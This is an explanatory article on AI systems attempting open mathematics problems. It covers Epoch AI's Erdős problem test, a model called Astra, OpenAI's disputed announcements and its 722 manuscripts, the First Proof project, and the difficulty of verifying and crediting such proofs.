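2. Choose any tree T with k points. An argument by induction shows that the total is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!. Here C(T) is the number of cases in which the row, from its first point up to the counted one, contains a copy of T rooted at the first point.
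3. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, so 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain T.

In one example, a graph has six points and seven edges, and a tree has four points. The total is 2 × 7 × 120 = 1,680, but a graph without the tree would have a total of at most 2 × 720 = 1,440. At least 240 cases must therefore contain the tree.

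People contributed the question, the tools and Lean's library of earlier results. Nobody guided Astra during the attempt, though Bloom wrote an informal explanation afterwards. Astra could recall the general techniques, counting in two ways and induction, because they are in any textbook on the subject. It apparently had to search for what to count and for an inequality that would make the induction work. It succeeded in one of three attempts, after 20 hours and $363. The other attempts started with much the same information, so success probably depended partly on which ideas Astra happened to try.

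It is hard to tell exactly which parts of a solution were recalled and which were found by search. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

Repeated attempts can also improve a result. Another problem concerns the primes that divide sums of two different numbers from a set. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that, for a set of n numbers, the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n. Astra found three different proofs of much faster growth, at least in proportion to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

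### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

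Finding those papers was useful, but it was like looking up the factors of RSA-260 after someone had published them. GPT-5 had access to information that Bloom lacked, so its answers did not show how well it could reason from the facts Bloom had.

Original proofs followed within a few months. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes a January 2026 proof that the mathematician Terence Tao judged "more or less autonomous", after some initial feedback from people. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proof, and another AI tool, Aristotle, translated it into Lean and fixed minor errors. People then used AI tools to make it readable and connect it to earlier research.

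Epoch AI's test avoids the mistake of 2025 because nobody knew a complete solution to any of the 68 problems when the test began. But a recent paper can already contain most of the solution to an open problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten August results drew on ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

### First Proof's unpublished problems

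Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes another way to keep answers out of a model's training data. For the First Proof project, a group of mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research that they had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Because the problems had been solved, a model's failure can't mean that no solution exists, as it might with an Erdős problem.

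The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. Scientific American reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

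For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 referees grade 39 answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven problems basically right. Nature concluded that the models had not matched top mathematicians.

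That conclusion needs some care, because the mathematicians had a perfect score only because they chose problems that they, as specialists in the right field, had already solved. A fairer comparison would give other mathematicians the ten problems and a deadline. The results also date from June, before OpenAI released Astra.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service.

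Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate, since one family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it thought significant. The three-hour figure also excludes failed attempts, which may well have taken longer. If every attempt took three hours, the model used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 for each family.

OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

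Checking has been slow. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of release, one with a sign error and two that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty papers in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

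By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even when a Lean proof is valid, a person must confirm that it proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

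OpenAI later said it had proved that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics exists, which is part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. If he is right, the proof may be valid and still not solve that part of the problem.

The Navier–Stokes result also took far more compute than the October papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* puts the time at 88 hours, plus 17 to produce and check the Lean proof. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. Outsiders would need to see how a single agent did on the same problem to know how much the extra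 computing helped.

The starting information is also disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Astra had solved five by the start of September. A newer model therefore probably solved more of these problems than repeated attempts with Astra did, though OpenAI may have spent more on each problem than Epoch AI had.

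### Had anyone really tried?

Sceptics can argue that AI systems solve open problems because few people have worked on them. Tao has warned that a problem can stay open for fifty years without anyone seriously attempting it, as happened with many of the easier Erdős problems. He also notes that people announce successes but rarely report failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of successful and failed attempts that showed success rates of only 1 to 2 per cent in early 2026, mostly on easier problems.

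Bloom had made the same complaint about using his website as a benchmark, and he chose the 68 problems partly to answer it. One dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he later called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In 1998 Tom Bohman published a construction that got the fraction down to about 22 per cent. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes, so the conjecture is false. It succeeded in two of four attempts, once for $405 and once for $1,384.

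An earlier case is Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which implied that the number of pairs of points one unit apart in a plane could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Many mathematicians had already written papers on it, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it and failed, so lack of human effort can't explain these results.

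Decades of human effort on a problem don't show how much thinking it needs. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is short, so experts may have missed it because they kept looking elsewhere. A solver could find such a proof by trying more ideas or by judging better which ones to try. Astra's results suggest that both matter. It solved a problem about colouring infinite graphs in all six attempts, once for only $47. The other four models failed at it with $300, which suggests that Astra's training made most of the difference. Astra solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, so the extra attempts mattered there.

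The objection that models start with more information than people is harder to answer. A mathematician who read one paper an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 238 years to read the 476,000 papers that Epoch AI supplied, and a model's training covers much more than mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof that used Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the present state. Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, said that people had overlooked this technique despite years of work on the problem. A number theorist who had never studied Markov chains could hardly have found this proof.

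Mathematicians can look up the same papers, but they have to know what to look for, whereas a trained model can recall a technique from another field while it works. In a separate test on conjectures about number sequences, access to this collection didn't improve the models' results, either because the models already knew what they needed or because they couldn't find it.

A model that has read the mathematical literature needs far less search because it can draw on the work of generations of mathematicians. The $300 doesn't include the cost of that work.

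Nobody recorded how many hours mathematicians had spent on these problems, so the results can't show whether Astra needed less thinking than they did. The results also don't show whether Astra could have thought of the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his research, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Proofs also start from accepted axioms, so these results don't test Zahavy's claim that language models can't arrive at new ones. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October papers were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts expected, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.
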